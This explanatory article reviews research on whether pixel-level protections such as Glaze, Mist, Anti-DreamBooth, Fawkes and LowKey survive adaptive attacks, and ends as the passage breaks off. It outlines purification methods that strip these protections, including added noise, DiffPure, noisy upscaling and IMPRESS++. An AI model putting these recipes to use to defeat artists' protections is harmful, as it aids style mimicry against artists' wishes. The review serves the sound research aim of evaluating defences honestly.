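# Do protections against generative-model training survive adaptive attacks?

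## How can changing an image's pixels stop a model from learning from it?

A protection against generative-model training is a small change that the owner of an image makes to it before publishing it. The image should still look right to people, but a model trained on it should learn little of use. Free tools such as Glaze, Mist and Nightshade make such changes to digital art. *Adversarial Perturbations Cannot Reliably Protect Artists From Generative AI* (Hönig, Rando and colleagues, 2024) reports that people had downloaded such tools more than a million times by 2024. Researchers first tried the idea against face recognition and image classifiers, before today's image generators existed. The makers of the art tools mostly reported strong protection in their own tests, but later testers who tried to get around the tools reported much less.

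Illustrators who live on commissions have to show work online to get them. For *Glaze*, the paper that introduced the tool of that name, Shan, Cryan and colleagues (2023) surveyed about 1,200 people, nearly all of them artists. Over 95% of the artists posted their work online. Of those, 53% expected to cut back or take work down, or had already done so, and 55% of that group thought this would significantly affect their careers. They fear style mimicry, in which somebody downloads a portfolio, gives an image generator a little extra training on it, and can then make new pictures in that style on any subject. A Reddit user did this to the American artist Hollie Mengert, training a model on her style and giving the model away. Shan and his co-workers estimate that mimicking a style takes about 20 works and, on average, 18 minutes on an ordinary graphics card.

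### The model and its internal code

The generator is usually a latent diffusion model. Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues (2021), in *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models*, introduced the design, and Stable Diffusion, the open model that most copyists have used, follows it. Two of its components matter for protection. The first is an encoder $\mathcal{E}$, which compresses an image $x$ into a much smaller array of numbers, the latent code $z = \mathcal{E}(x)$. A matching decoder turns codes back into pictures. The second is the denoiser, which works only on codes and never on pixels. In training, the software adds random noise $n$ to a code, and the denoiser has to predict the noise from the noisy code $z_t$, the noise level $t$ and the caption $c$. The training loss is the average squared error of that prediction:

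$$L = \mathbb{E}\,\| n - n_\theta(z_t, t, c) \|^2$$

To make a new picture, the model starts from pure noise, removes a little of it at a time, guided by a text prompt, and decodes the result.

Rombach et al. train the encoder and decoder once and reuse them for many denoisers, so people who fine-tune the same release of Stable Diffusion normally use the same public encoder. Liang and Wu (2023), in *Mist*, point out that most methods of adapting the model leave the encoder unchanged, probably because retraining it could shift the codes the denoiser depends on. This helps people who design protections, because they know the target in advance and it usually stays the same.

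Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model on a small set of images. To mimic a style, Hönig and his co-authors caption each picture, append a special word such as the artist's name, and continue training with the ordinary loss. Using that word in a prompt then produces the style. Without fine-tuning, asking a model for "a painting by" somebody works for Van Gogh but fails for artists whom the training data barely covers, who are often the most vulnerable. DreamBooth, a similar method, does this for a particular person or object. It ties a rare word to the subject using roughly three to five photographs, as the survey *Text-to-Image Synthesis* (2024) describes, and adds a second loss term that keeps the model from forgetting what other members of the subject's class look like.

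### Why a faint change can move the code a long way

A colour image of 512 by 512 pixels consists of 786,432 numbers. Because the encoder is differentiable, a program can calculate whether raising or lowering each number slightly would move the code towards a chosen target. It then changes every number slightly in the helpful direction. Each change has almost no effect alone, but the effects add up because they all move the code towards the target. The program repeats these steps, and whenever a pixel strays too far from its original value, it moves the pixel back to the limit. This procedure, called projected gradient descent, is the standard way to make adversarial examples, which are slightly altered inputs that cause a model to make mistakes.

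Random noise of the same strength has much less effect than computed changes, because the effects of its individual pixel changes mostly cancel out. In *Raising the Cost of Malicious AI-Powered Image Editing*, Salman, Khaddaj and colleagues (2023) found that adding uniform random noise to a photograph barely altered the resulting edits, while computed changes of the same intensity spoiled them.

Xue, Liang and colleagues (2023), in *Toward effective protection against diffusion based mimicry through score distillation*, measured how far three existing tools move an image's code. After they put pixels and codes on a common scale, the shift in the code could be ten times the shift in the pixels. They also bypassed the encoder and altered codes directly, allowing changes nearly ten times as large as those allowed for pixels, and the denoiser still predicted the noise reasonably well. They conclude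 that the encoder is the weak component and the denoiser is fairly robust. On this account, even a tool designed to disturb the denoiser gets most of its effect from the encoder, because the calculation has to run back through the encoder to reach the pixels. Their experiments covered editing and textual inversion, a lighter technique that learns a new word and leaves the model's weights unchanged, so the finding is less certain for full fine-tuning, which changes the denoiser itself.

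### The general form of a protection

The owner publishes

$$x' = x + \delta, \qquad \|\delta\| \le \varepsilon$$

in place of $x$. Here $\delta$ is the perturbation and $\varepsilon$ is the perturbation budget. Most often the budget caps how far any single colour value may move. A common choice is 8/255, which means at most 8 steps on a scale that runs from 0 to 255. Wang, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *BridgePure*, define success in terms of the outcome: a protection works if a model trained on the protected images does worse at the task in question. Written as an optimisation problem, the owner wants

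$$\max_{\|\delta\| \le \varepsilon} \; L(\theta^*;\, x) \quad \text{where} \quad \theta^* = \arg\min_\theta L(\theta;\, x + \delta).$$

The protector chooses the perturbation so that someone who trains as well as possible on the altered images ends up with a model that performs badly on the originals.

Nobody solves this exactly, because the inner line is a whole training run that will happen later, on somebody else's computer, with software the image's owner can't choose. Each tool instead optimises a stand-in, a quantity that a program can compute now, and its makers hope that a bad value of the stand-in will mean the real training run also goes badly. The tools differ mainly in which stand-in they use.

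Many papers call the protection an "attack", because the techniques come from research on fooling models. In that sense, Mist is an attack on the model. Shan and his co-workers instead call mimicry the attack and Glaze the defence. Other names for a protection include "cloak", "immunization" and "availability attack". From here on, a protection is the owner's change to the data, and the attacker is whoever trains on protected data against the owner's wishes and tries to defeat the protection. An adaptive attack is one that the attacker chooses or designs with a specific protection in mind.

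### Three tools, three stand-ins

Glaze computes its perturbation in three steps. It first chooses a target style $T$ that is clearly unlike the artist's own. To do so it measures how far each style in a large collection lies from the artist's work in the model's feature space, and draws one at random from those between the 50th and 75th percentile of distance. Next, an image-to-image model repaints the artwork in style $T$. The repainted version, $\Omega(x,T)$, keeps the subject and the composition. Glaze then looks for a perturbation that brings the code of the original close to the code of the repainted version:

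$$\min_\delta \; \|\mathcal{E}(x+\delta) - \mathcal{E}(\Omega(x,T))\|^2 + \alpha \cdot \max(\text{LPIPS}(x+\delta,\, x) - p,\; 0)$$

The second term is the budget. It uses LPIPS, a learned measure of how different two images look to a person. The penalty is zero while the LPIPS distance is below the threshold $p$ and grows as the distance rises above it.

Repainting the picture in style $T$ lets the perturbation concentrate on style. Earlier cloaks against face recognition moved every feature of an image at once. For art, that wastes most of the perturbation budget on the shapes and positions of objects, which nobody needs to hide. The original and its repainted version share their content, so their codes differ mostly in style, and moving the original's code toward the other mostly changes style. A model fine-tuned on such images should associate the artist's name with something between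 the real style and $T$. Shan and colleagues argue that even a partial shift is enough, because a blend of clashing styles, such as thick oil strokes in a realist portrait, is no use to a mimic. They also advise artists to use the same $T$ for every work.

Mist drops the repainting and, in the mode that targets the encoder, minimises $\|\mathcal{E}(x+\delta) - \mathcal{E}(y)\|$, where $y$ is a fixed image unrelated to the artist, a dense, repeating pattern of the word "MIST". Liang and Wu compared target images and found that a plain black one gave the weakest protection, high-contrast ones gave stronger protection, and repetitive ones held up better after cropping and resizing. They tried only four images, though, and say larger experiments are necessary.

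The default version of Mist adds a second term that raises the denoiser's training error. That term comes from AdvDM, an earlier tool for paintings that *Adversarial Example Does Good* (2023) introduced with a budget of 8/255. Mist's budget is 17/255. Liang and Wu combined the two terms because the denoiser term was stronger against textual inversion, which leaves the denoiser fixed, while the encoder term was stronger against DreamBooth, which changes the denoiser but not the encoder. This is expected, because a perturbation computed against a particular component can become less effective once the attacker changes that component.

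Anti-DreamBooth tries to deal with exactly this problem. Van Le, Phung and colleagues (2023), in *Anti-DreamBooth*, wanted to protect photographs of people from fake personalised images, though Hönig and his co-authors later found the tool effective for style as well. Its stand-in is the denoiser's error, which it maximises. But the denoiser that matters is the one the attacker will have after fine-tuning, so the tool simulates the fine-tuning as it goes along:

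- It copies the current model and trains the copy briefly on clean reference photographs of the person.
- It adjusts the perturbations to raise the copy's error on the photographs that the person wants to publish.
- It trains the main model on the perturbed photographs, as an attacker would, and starts again from there.

The perturbation therefore has to be updated as the model adapts to it. Van Le and his co-workers also tested a variant that pulled the model's output towards a single target image, but it gave almost no protection. A target image is also central to Mist's encoder mode, but Mist sets the target for the encoder's output, while the unsuccessful variant worked through the denoiser. This fits Xue's view that the denoiser is hard to mislead.

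### Unlearnable examples and shortcuts

The older counterpart of these tools was made for classifiers, models that sort images into categories such as "cat" and "lorry". Huang, Ma and colleagues (2021) named the approach in *Unlearnable Examples*. An unlearnable example is a training image with a perturbation that makes a model trained on it perform badly on normal images. Huang and colleagues used "error-minimizing" noise as the perturbation, which makes the image so easy to classify that the training error is already close to zero. A network learns by correcting its errors, so it learns little from such an image.

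They tested a budget of 8/255 on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small pictures in ten categories. A common network called ResNet-18 classified 94.77% of new pictures correctly after training on the clean collection, but only 19.93% after training on the unlearnable version. Random guessing would score 10%. They had perturbed every image in the training set, which an owner who controls only a few of the images a company collects could not do.

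Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Availability Attacks Create Shortcuts*, asked why this works, and why quite different methods of making the perturbation all seemed to work. A shortcut is a feature that goes along with the right answer in the training data but is unrelated to it in general. For example, a classifier may recognise cows by the grass behind them. To test whether the perturbations were shortcuts, the team gave each one the label of the image it came from and fitted a linear model, one of the simplest classifiers, to the perturbations alone. It classified the perturbations from four of five methods with 100% accuracy and those from the fifth with 91.5%. The same kind of model reached 49.9% on the clean images.

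So the perturbation is a far easier clue to the label than the picture, and once a network can lower its error by using the perturbation, training does little to make it learn from the picture. In the reverse experiment, which is more convincing, Yu's group generated artificial perturbations that were easy to separate by category, without optimising them against a network. These protected the data about as well as optimised ones. Generating them for ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, took seconds instead of dozens of hours.

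The evidence for this idea concerns classifiers. Style mimicry has no category label, and the closest equivalent is the special word in the captions. If the idea carries over, fine-tuning would tie the artist's name to the perturbation, or to the false style it produces in the code, and less to the artist's actual brushwork.

In either case, the protection hides a picture's content from one kind of learning but leaves almost all of it in the file, including the brushwork. That is why a person can still see the picture. It is also why attackers use purification, which means processing a protected image to remove or weaken its perturbation before training.

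### Looking right and being useless

Artists want the published image to be faithful to the original but of little value for training, two goals that Wang and colleagues call "somewhat at odds". Van Le and colleagues' tests of Anti-DreamBooth illustrate this trade-off. They raised the budget step by step, fine-tuned a model on each person's protected photographs, and counted how often the generated pictures contained no detectable face, which counts as a success for the protection.

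| Budget | Visible difference from the original (LPIPS) | Generated pictures with no detectable face |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (no protection) | – | 7% |
| 0.01 | 0.01 | 8% |
| 0.03 | 0.12 | 44% |
| 0.05 (default) | 0.21 | 63% |
| 0.10 | 0.40 | 76% |
| 0.15 | 0.50 | 80% |

The smallest budget barely changes the photograph and, by this measure, barely affects the attacker's model. Most of the gain in protection comes between 0.01 and 0.05. Larger budgets steadily degrade the image for a modest further gain. Saving an image as a JPEG also tends to remove pixel-level protections. A larger budget helps them survive, as *DCT-Shield* (2025) notes, but leaves the image noisy. How much noise is tolerable depends on the owner. Over 92% of the artists in the Glaze survey found that tool's perturbations small enough not to disrupt the value of their art.

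The conflict stems from the encoder itself, which Rombach and colleagues designed to discard detail that people cannot perceive. If it did so perfectly, a change too faint to see would never reach the code, and only visible perturbations would have any effect. Protections of this kind therefore depend on the encoder registering some changes that people don't notice. Anything that reduces how many of those changes get through, such as a better encoder or a cleaning step before it, limits what the protections can do.

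### Fine-tuning, large-scale training and editing

"Protecting an image from AI" covers at least three different tasks, and evidence about one does not automatically apply to the others.

Editing involves no training. Somebody gives a finished model a single photograph and asks for a change, such as putting two men who are watching tennis into a wedding. Salman and colleagues built PhotoGuard to prevent this. Its simpler version makes the encoder give the photograph roughly the code of a plain grey image. The stronger version targets the whole editing process to make the final output grey, but it takes so much memory that Salman and colleagues could run the calculation through only a few of the denoising steps. Each image is protected separately, and the perturbation has to disrupt one pass through one model. However, the owner may not have access to that model. According to *MIRAGE* (2026),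 most of the powerful editors are now black boxes that outsiders can reach only through a company's interface, so an owner cannot compute a perturbation on them directly. People have also used AdvDM and Mist against editing, although their makers designed them for art.

In large-scale training, by contrast, one artist's portfolio is a tiny fraction of the data. LAION, the collection behind Stable Diffusion, contains some 5 billion images. Perturbing twenty paintings will not make a model trained on that many images fail, and a company training from scratch may also use a different encoder from the one the perturbation was computed for. Nightshade, which tries to corrupt what a model learns about one chosen concept, is the best-known tool aimed at training on this scale. *Protective Perturbations against Unauthorized Data Usage in Diffusion-based Image Generation*, a survey by Peng, Yang and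 colleagues (2024), describes Nightshade as pushing images of one concept towards an unrelated concept in the latent code.

Fine-tuning lies in between, and it is what Glaze and Anti-DreamBooth were made to protect against. The training set is small and comes almost entirely from one person, so the owner can hope to have perturbed all of it. The protection weakens when some of the images are clean. When Van Le and colleagues fine-tuned on four photographs of a person, the share of generated pictures without a detectable face fell from 63% with all four protected to 29% with two of them replaced by clean ones. With three clean photographs it was 8%, about the same as with no protection.

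## What makes an attack adaptive, and why does the artist have to move first?

Glaze's makers list on their website seven ways someone might try to strip the protection from a picture: taking a screenshot, cropping, filtering out noise, resizing, compressing, smoothing and adding noise. They write that none of these breaks Glaze. Someone who runs through this fixed set of attacks doesn't study how Glaze works or try something different when an attempt fails.

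*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018), a paper on defences for image classifiers, defines an adaptive attack as one that the attacker constructs after the defender has fully specified the defence. The attacker uses knowledge of the defence and is limited only by the threat model, which states what the attacker wants, knows, has and can do. The same operation can be a fixed attack or an adaptive one, depending on why the attacker chose it. Blurring a picture is a fixed attack if the attacker chose it because it is on the standard list, but an adaptive one if the attacker chose it after finding that the perturbation is in the finest detail.

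Fixed lists are also weak because the protector can prepare for them. *Fast and Strong Image Protection against Diffusion Personalization* (2026), for example, trains its perturbation generator against a simulated attacker who purifies every image first, but real attackers can do something else. *A Gradient based Adversarial Augmentation Framework for Mitigating Unlearnable Datasets* (2026) describes a training method that chooses image operations during training according to how strongly each one affects the model's loss. An owner who knew this could build a shortcut that survives conversion to greyscale, but the paper argues that the method would then shift its weight to operations the owner had not anticipated.

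### Ten defences, then thirteen

Researchers learned to distrust fixed tests while studying adversarial examples, where the attacker is the one who alters the image. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, Carlini and Wagner (2017) tested ten recently proposed methods for detecting such images against attackers who knew nothing about the detector, only its general type, or everything about it. All ten failed against attacks designed specifically for them. Five added no robustness, three added a little, and two helped only on simple datasets.

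One of the ten blurred each image slightly before classifying it. This corrected 80% of the weaker adversarial examples when the attacker computed them without accounting for the blur. Carlini and Wagner then treated the blur as one more layer of the network and computed the perturbation through it. The attack succeeded again, with no larger change to the image than it needed without the blur.

Another defence ran the network many times with random parts switched off and flagged images on which the answers varied. It still caught 60% of the images altered by Carlini and Wagner's first adapted attack. After working out why, they changed the quantity that the attack optimised and fooled the defence 98% of the time. If they had stopped after the first attempt, the defence would have looked fairly good. It did make attacks harder, since the perturbation on colour photographs had to be about five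 times larger, but people still could not see it.

Hardly any papers proposing a defence tested it against adaptive attacks in 2017, but nearly all did by 2020. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) picked thirteen recent defences from leading machine-learning conferences and got around every one using only known techniques. The original testers had often reused an attack that beat an earlier defence, without adapting it to the new one. No single strategy would have worked against all thirteen, and Tramèr and colleagues conclude that adaptive attacks can't be automated because each has to fit its target. A paper's claim that it tested a defence adaptively is therefore weak evidence that the defence works, and how hard the testers tried matters more.

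Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, turned this experience into advice for testers. Calling a defence secure means claiming that no attack within the threat model works. Failed attacks can support that claim but can't prove it. Resisting non-adaptive attacks is "necessary but not sufficient". Testers should also assume that the attacker knows how the defence works, a rule cryptographers call Kerckhoffs' principle. The defender may keep something small secret, such as a key, if it is easy to replace and an attacker can't extract it by querying the system.

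Glaze's makers distribute the program for free but keep its code closed, "so as to raise the bar for adaptive attacks". This probably makes an attacker's work harder, but it fits badly with the requirement that a secret be replaceable. If the secret gets out, the makers can change the program, but that won't change the pictures other people have already downloaded.

### The argument from moving second

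With adversarial examples, the company commits to a classifier and the attacker perturbs images afterwards, with as many attempts as it takes. With protections, the owner perturbs the image and publishes it, and the trainer responds. The mathematics is much the same in both cases, but the advantage of moving second has passed from the person who perturbs to the person who trains. Radiya-Dixit, Hong and colleagues (2021), in *Data Poisoning Won't Save You From Facial Recognition*, built an argument on this reversal, and Hönig and colleagues later applied it to art. It runs roughly as follows:

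1. Once somebody has downloaded an image, the owner cannot change the perturbation in that copy.
2. Copies persist in other people's archives, and what they show stays useful for years.
3. The trainer chooses the model, the training method and the date afterwards, and need not tell anyone.
4. The owner can compute a perturbation only against models and methods that people know about when the image goes online.

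So the perturbation has to work against methods that do not yet exist, while the trainer needs only one method that defeats it.

Radiya-Dixit and her co-authors describe this as a game in rounds. In each round, people publish newly perturbed pictures and the trainer adds them to a collection. If the trainer finds a method that overcomes all perturbations used so far, the trainer can use the pictures collected up to that date and ignore everything newer. A better protection tool released in the next round has no effect on that training. The researchers therefore reject the comparison with an arms race, in which each side can answer the other's last move.

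The trainer has two further advantages. First, a tool for the general public has to be available to everyone, so the trainer can experiment with it, whereas the owner never sees the trainer's model and doesn't find out whether the perturbation worked. Second, the trainer's task is easier than making a classifier robust, which is usually hard because the attacker can compute new perturbations against the improved version. Here the perturbation stays the same, so the trainer has to overcome it only once.

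### Cloaks against face recognition

Radiya-Dixit's group tested the argument on two tools that perturb photographs of faces. Fawkes, released in July 2020 by the University of Chicago researchers who later made Glaze, had over 500,000 downloads by April 2021. LowKey appeared in January 2021. Both move a photograph's features away from those of the real face, so that a recogniser that has stored perturbed photographs of a person will fail to match them to a new, unperturbed one.

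The experiments used more than 50,000 pictures of 530 celebrities. One celebrity at a time played the user and perturbed the 70% of their pictures that the trainer could collect. The recogniser converted every picture into a list of features and gave each new picture the name of its nearest match. The team measured how often it misidentified the user's remaining, unperturbed pictures and averaged the result over 20 users. The tools worked well against a recogniser that took no precautions, which was wrong 55 to 77% of the time for users with cloaks and 8% of the time for users without.

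In the next experiment, the trainer could use the cloaking tools but didn't know their inner workings. The trainer ran public photographs of 265 other celebrities through the tools, then fine-tuned the recogniser to give the same name to the original and cloaked versions of each picture. This required no uncloaked pictures of the user. Afterwards, the error rate for users who cloaked their pictures was no higher than for the average person. The team also trained a detector on pictures of 25 people, and it detected cloaked pictures of 20 other people with 99.8% precision and recall.

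A different trainer knew nothing about cloaks and just switched to a newer recognition model. The original Fawkes substantially raised the error rate of only one recogniser, the one it was computed against. An April 2021 update produced a 100% error rate on its new target and also worked against several older models, but it failed against MagFace, a model from March 2021. LowKey worked even against MagFace. It did much worse against CLIP, a general image model that the team had adapted to faces, which misidentified 16% of LowKey's pictures compared with about 8% of ordinary ones.

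Radiya-Dixit and her co-authors present these results as evidence that a trainer can simply wait. The dates support that only in part. MagFace came out a month before the Fawkes update, and CLIP in the same month as LowKey, so in those cases the cloaks failed against a model that already existed. To test the effect of waiting several years, they used ordinary object recognition. They computed perturbations with a budget of 16/255 against four models from around 2015 and showed the perturbed images to later models. A model from December 2015 recognised 8% of them at its first guess, compared with 76% of clean images. A model from October 2020 recognised 57%, compared with 83%. The perturbations had lost most of their effect in five years, though progress between those dates was uneven. The experiment also did not test models trained on the perturbed images.

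Updating the tool did little for existing users. The updated cloak alone completely defeated one model, but that model's error rate was only 6% when half of a person's pictures carried the original cloak and half the updated one. A single unprotected picture also greatly weakened the cloaks, probably because a face recognition system needs only one good match. A fine-tuned image generator learns from the whole set, and in Van Le's tests of Anti-DreamBooth, the protection declined more gradually as clean photographs replaced protected ones. So the overall argument carries over from faces to art, but these numbers may not.

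### How well the premises hold

Owners can no longer control a copy of their work once someone has downloaded it, but how long the copy stays useful depends on what it shows. Faces change slowly, and Radiya-Dixit's group cites evidence that a system trained on pictures of somebody at 20 can still recognise them at 30. An artist may change style within a few years, and an illustration for this month's magazine may have earned most of its money by next month. For such work, a protection that fails after five years has already provided much of the benefit the artist needed. But it has to last that long, and MagFace appeared only eight months after the first version of Fawkes.

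Artists can also protect new work with a newer tool. After Hönig and his co-authors told Glaze's makers about their attacks, the makers released version 2.1, which was more resistant to those attacks. The makers concede on their website that a future algorithm could leave "previously protected art vulnerable", and Shan and colleagues advise artists to rely on opt-outs and removal requests for work that is already online. Mimicry needs few pictures, so someone who already has enough pictures with broken protection has little need for new ones, unless the artist's style has changed. Newer tools therefore help a newcomer more than an artist with a long-standing portfolio.

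*SoK* (2021), a survey of tools against face recognition, raises the more hopeful possibility that adding protected pictures to a database could slowly disguise a person's features. But a trainer can avoid this by using only older pictures, and the survey found no existing tool that gives long-term protection.

Many trainers may not bother to adapt, and the second-mover argument doesn't rule that out. The Fawkes team partly counted on it. In UChicago News' *A new tool to protect yourself against facial recognition software*, they expected developers to respond to the cloaks but hoped to make recognition without consent harder and more expensive. But a trainer can also defeat a protection without trying to, since companies replace old models with better ones anyway. Hönig's group found that Glaze protected much less well when they simply fine-tuned with a popular public script instead of the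 one Glaze's makers had used.

The trainer can also gain robustness without losing much accuracy. Radiya-Dixit's group built a system that ran MagFace first and used a more robust model only when MagFace was unsure. Fewer than 2% of clean pictures needed both models, and the system was at least as accurate on clean pictures as MagFace alone.

It is still uncertain whether someone will always find a method that defeats a given perturbation. In *Adversarial Attacks for Good*, a survey of protections for images, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) argue that the approach has a long future because models remain sensitive to faint perturbations after a decade of new architectures. Radiya-Dixit and her co-authors agree that somebody could compute a new perturbation that fools CLIP. New perturbations can exploit a new model's weaknesses to help protect future pictures, but an older picture stays protected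 only if the perturbation already in it happens to exploit one of those weaknesses.

The argument shows that the owner can have no guarantee, but it doesn't show that every protection will fail. But there is a general reason to expect failure in the long run. People can still see the style in a protected picture, so a model that picked out the same features people do would learn it too.

### A ladder of attackers

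A claim that a protection "works" means little without a description of the attacker it works against. The attackers in this literature fall into roughly four groups, ordered by their resources and knowledge.

| Attacker | What the attacker does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Does nothing special | Trains on the protected images with the usual software | The recogniser that took no precautions against Fawkes and LowKey |
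| Uses ordinary tools | Tries noise, upscaling, another script or a newer model, and keeps what works | Hönig and colleagues' attacks on Glaze and Mist |
| Has the protection tool | Runs it on other images and learns from the pairs of originals and protected versions | Radiya-Dixit and colleagues' trainer with access to the cloaking tools |
| Knows the algorithm | Designs an attack around the exact calculation | Carlini and Wagner's attack through the blur |

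Each attacker in the table can do everything that the attackers above it can, so a protection that fails against ordinary tools also fails against better-informed attackers. Success against ordinary tools is no evidence that the protection will work against someone who has the program. All of these attackers can also wait before they attack.

The boundaries aren't sharp. Glaze's code is closed, but its makers have published the method, so a capable attacker knows much more than they could learn from the program alone. Having the tool might also help an attacker less if each user's perturbation depended on their own secret, because what the attacker learned from other people's pictures might not carry over. Radiya-Dixit's group called designing such a protection an open problem and noted that it would not stop a trainer who waits.

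Zhang and colleagues grade tests similarly, separating those with no countermeasures, routine operations such as compression, and informed attackers. They find that protections collapse most often against informed attackers, and that researchers still test most protections mainly against static or weakly adaptive attackers. Their survey lists both Glaze and Nightshade as "Non-Adaptive", which is a little harsh on Glaze, because its makers tested it against an attacker who compressed the pictures and then upscaled them.

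## Why did Glaze, Mist and Anti-DreamBooth do worse in outside tests than in their makers' tests?

The makers of all three tools reported that copying from protected pictures mostly failed. But each team used its own pictures, judges and measures, so nobody can compare their results directly.

| Tool | Pictures | Measure | Without protection | With protection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Glaze | 4 working artists, 9 historical painters | Share of artists' ratings that called the protection successful | 4–5% | 93–94% |
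| Mist | Mainly paintings by Van Gogh | Precision, an automatic score of likeness to the originals, after DreamBooth training | 0.88 | 0.10 |
| Anti-DreamBooth | Photographs of 50 people | Good-quality pictures out of six, as counted by 40 participants | 4.72 | 0.42 |

Shan and colleagues relied most on human judgement. They showed artists four original works beside four imitations by a fine-tuned model and asked them to rate, on a five-point scale, how well the protection had worked. The top two ratings counted as success. The ratings came from the survey already mentioned and from a longer one, covering attacks on Glaze, that 151 of the same artists answered. An automatic test gave a similar result. The researchers used CLIP, a general image model, to predict the genre of each imitation, and for 96% of the imitations of protected work, the artist's own genre was not among the top three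 predictions.

The same team tried to defeat Glaze by adding noise to the protected pictures or compressing them as JPEGs, but raters still judged the protection successful over 87% of the time. When the team then cleaned up the results with a denoiser or an upscaler (a program that enlarges a picture and fills in plausible detail), the figure fell only to about 85%. They also retrained the encoder on pairs of original and protected paintings, much as Radiya-Dixit and colleagues had retrained their face recogniser, and the figure stayed above 88%.

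These tests made it hard for any attack to succeed. Artists counted an ugly imitation as a success for the protection, so Glaze got the same credit whether it had misled the model or the model had learned to draw noise. According to the paper, the tests also applied the denoiser and the upscaler to the finished imitations, after the model had already learned from noisy or compressed pictures. An attacker who cleans the pictures before training avoids this problem.

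Liang and Wu tested Mist by cropping the edges off each protected picture and enlarging the rest. They write that only Mist remained effective in a comparison with Glaze and random noise, but their own scores show that it lost much of its effect. With DreamBooth, cropping and enlarging raised precision from 0.10 to 0.72, not far below the 0.88 for unprotected paintings given the same treatment. With textual inversion, precision was 0.44 against 1.00 for unprotected paintings, which suggests a strong effect. But FID, their other automatic score, suggests no effect. It rises as two sets of pictures become less alike, and it was 278 against 281 for unprotected paintings.

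Van Le and colleagues, who made Anti-DreamBooth, tested it on protected photographs that they had blurred or compressed. At one level of JPEG compression, the share of generated pictures with no detectable face fell from 63% to 8%, about the same as without protection. They still called the tool reasonably robust, because the pictures scored poorly on BRISQUE, a general measure of picture quality. But compression itself lowers quality, and they reported no BRISQUE score for pictures generated from compressed, unprotected photographs. So for both Mist and Anti-DreamBooth, the makers' tables already suggested that ordinary processing could undo much of the protection.

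### Weak imitators and weak cleaning tools

Hönig and colleagues published their study of all three tools at ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference, in 2025. Before trying any attacks, they found that Glaze did much worse when they fine-tuned a model with a public script.

The Glaze team then sent Hönig and colleagues the original script, which didn't match the paper. It fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 1.5 instead of version 2.1, and it produced worse imitations even from unprotected art. Hönig and colleagues suspect that the older model was the main reason. Both versions use the same encoder, so a change of encoder can't explain why the protection weakened. It takes little disruption to make a weak model's imitations useless, so Glaze's task was probably easier in its makers' tests than it would have been against a better model. The evidence for this is fairly thin, consisting of example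 pictures for one artist and no ratings of the original script's output.

The makers had also tested against weak cleaning tools. The strongest method of cleaning images at the time was *adversarial purification* with a diffusion model, known as DiffPure, but Shan and colleagues did not try it. The Mist team did, in *Adversarial Example Does Good*, using a model trained on photographs of 224 by 224 pixels, and noticed that the treatment also ruined imitations based on unprotected paintings. Their test therefore couldn't show whether the protection resisted cleaning or the cleaning tool damaged everything. DiffPure worked much better when Hönig and colleagues switched to a newer model.

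Their remaining objections concern measurement. Each team had picked its own artists, prompts and training procedure, so one tool might have done better only because its test was easier. Some teams also relied on automatic scores, which are poor at measuring whether a picture has captured an artist's style. The Glaze team acknowledged that its CLIP score could detect a change of genre but not a drop in quality, and had criticised the tests of IMPRESS, an earlier attack on Glaze, for relying on such scores.

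### How the four attacks work

Hönig and colleagues assembled four attacks, mostly from existing software. They wanted to test how well the tools withstood someone with little skill who tries several methods, not to find the best possible attack.

The simplest attack adds a little random noise to the protected pictures before training. The noise partly masks the computed pattern but doesn't remove it, and the model learns to draw some of the noise.

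DiffPure also starts with noise but then takes it out again. It mixes the protected picture $x'$ with random noise $n$:

$$x_t = \sqrt{\alpha_t}\; x' + \sqrt{1-\alpha_t}\; n$$

The closer $\alpha_t$ is to 1, the more of the picture remains. A diffusion model then removes the noise step by step, as it would when generating a new picture, except that it starts partway through, with the outlines of a painting already in place. The model is trained to produce ordinary-looking pictures, which don't contain computed perturbations, so it tends not to reproduce the perturbation. The attacker has to choose how much noise to add, because more noise removes more of the perturbation but also more of the brushwork. The team did this cleaning with Stable Diffusion XL, a larger and newer model than the one they fine-tuned.

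Noisy Upscaling makes a small change to an attack that Glaze's makers had tried, JPEG compression followed by upscaling. It adds random noise to the picture instead of compressing it. This makes a large difference because the upscaler's developers trained it on pictures with added random noise, along with a number for the strength of the noise, so it learned to remove this kind of noise while filling in detail. JPEG compression leaves different marks, and Hönig and colleagues found that the upscaler magnified them.

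The attack needs both steps. The attacker adds noise and sets the upscaler to handle noisy input, and the upscaler then redraws the fine detail, which removes both the noise and the perturbation. Noise alone covers the perturbation without removing it, and upscaling alone leaves it roughly as it was. All the software involved existed before the protections were released, and cleaning one picture took less than four minutes.

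IMPRESS++ builds on IMPRESS and is the most complicated of the four. If the encoder compresses an ordinary picture and the decoder restores it, the picture comes back almost unchanged. A protected picture may not, because the perturbation has moved its code. IMPRESS therefore searches for a second small change that produces a picture $x''$ which survives the round trip:

$$\mathcal{D}(\mathcal{E}(x'')) \approx x''$$

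Here $\mathcal{E}$ is the encoder and $\mathcal{D}$ the decoder. The extended version adds noise before this search. After fine-tuning, it learns a special word for the distorted look of the protected pictures, steers the model away from that word when generating, and cleans the resulting images with DiffPure.

IMPRESS++ requires access to the model's internals. The other three attacks only change the training images, so an attacker could also use them with a commercial service that fine-tunes a model on images that customers upload.

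### One test for all three tools

To compare the tools fairly, Hönig and colleagues tested them all with the same artists, prompts and judges. They chose ten artists with varied styles. Five were contemporary artists from the portfolio site ArtStation, and five were historical: Albrecht Dürer, Alphonse Mucha, Anna Ostroumova-Lebedeva, Edvard Munch and Edward Hopper. They checked that Stable Diffusion 2.1 could not already imitate the contemporary artists from their names alone.

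They protected 18 pictures by each artist with each tool, then fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 2.1 on the protected pictures, either as they were or after one of the four attacks. This gave fifteen scenarios, five for each of the three tools. In every scenario, the model for each artist generated pictures from the same ten prompts, which ranged from "a shoe" to a castle in the jungle.

The judges were paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk. They saw two pictures generated from the same prompt, one by a model trained on protected art and one by a model trained on the unprotected originals. Examples of the artist's real work appeared alongside. The workers chose which picture had the higher quality and, separately, which better matched the artist's style. Five people judged each pair. In a pilot, the answers had been barely better than random, so the team added a training session and control questions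 with obvious answers, and kept only the workers who got at least 80% of the control questions right.

They then calculated a success rate for each artist in each scenario:

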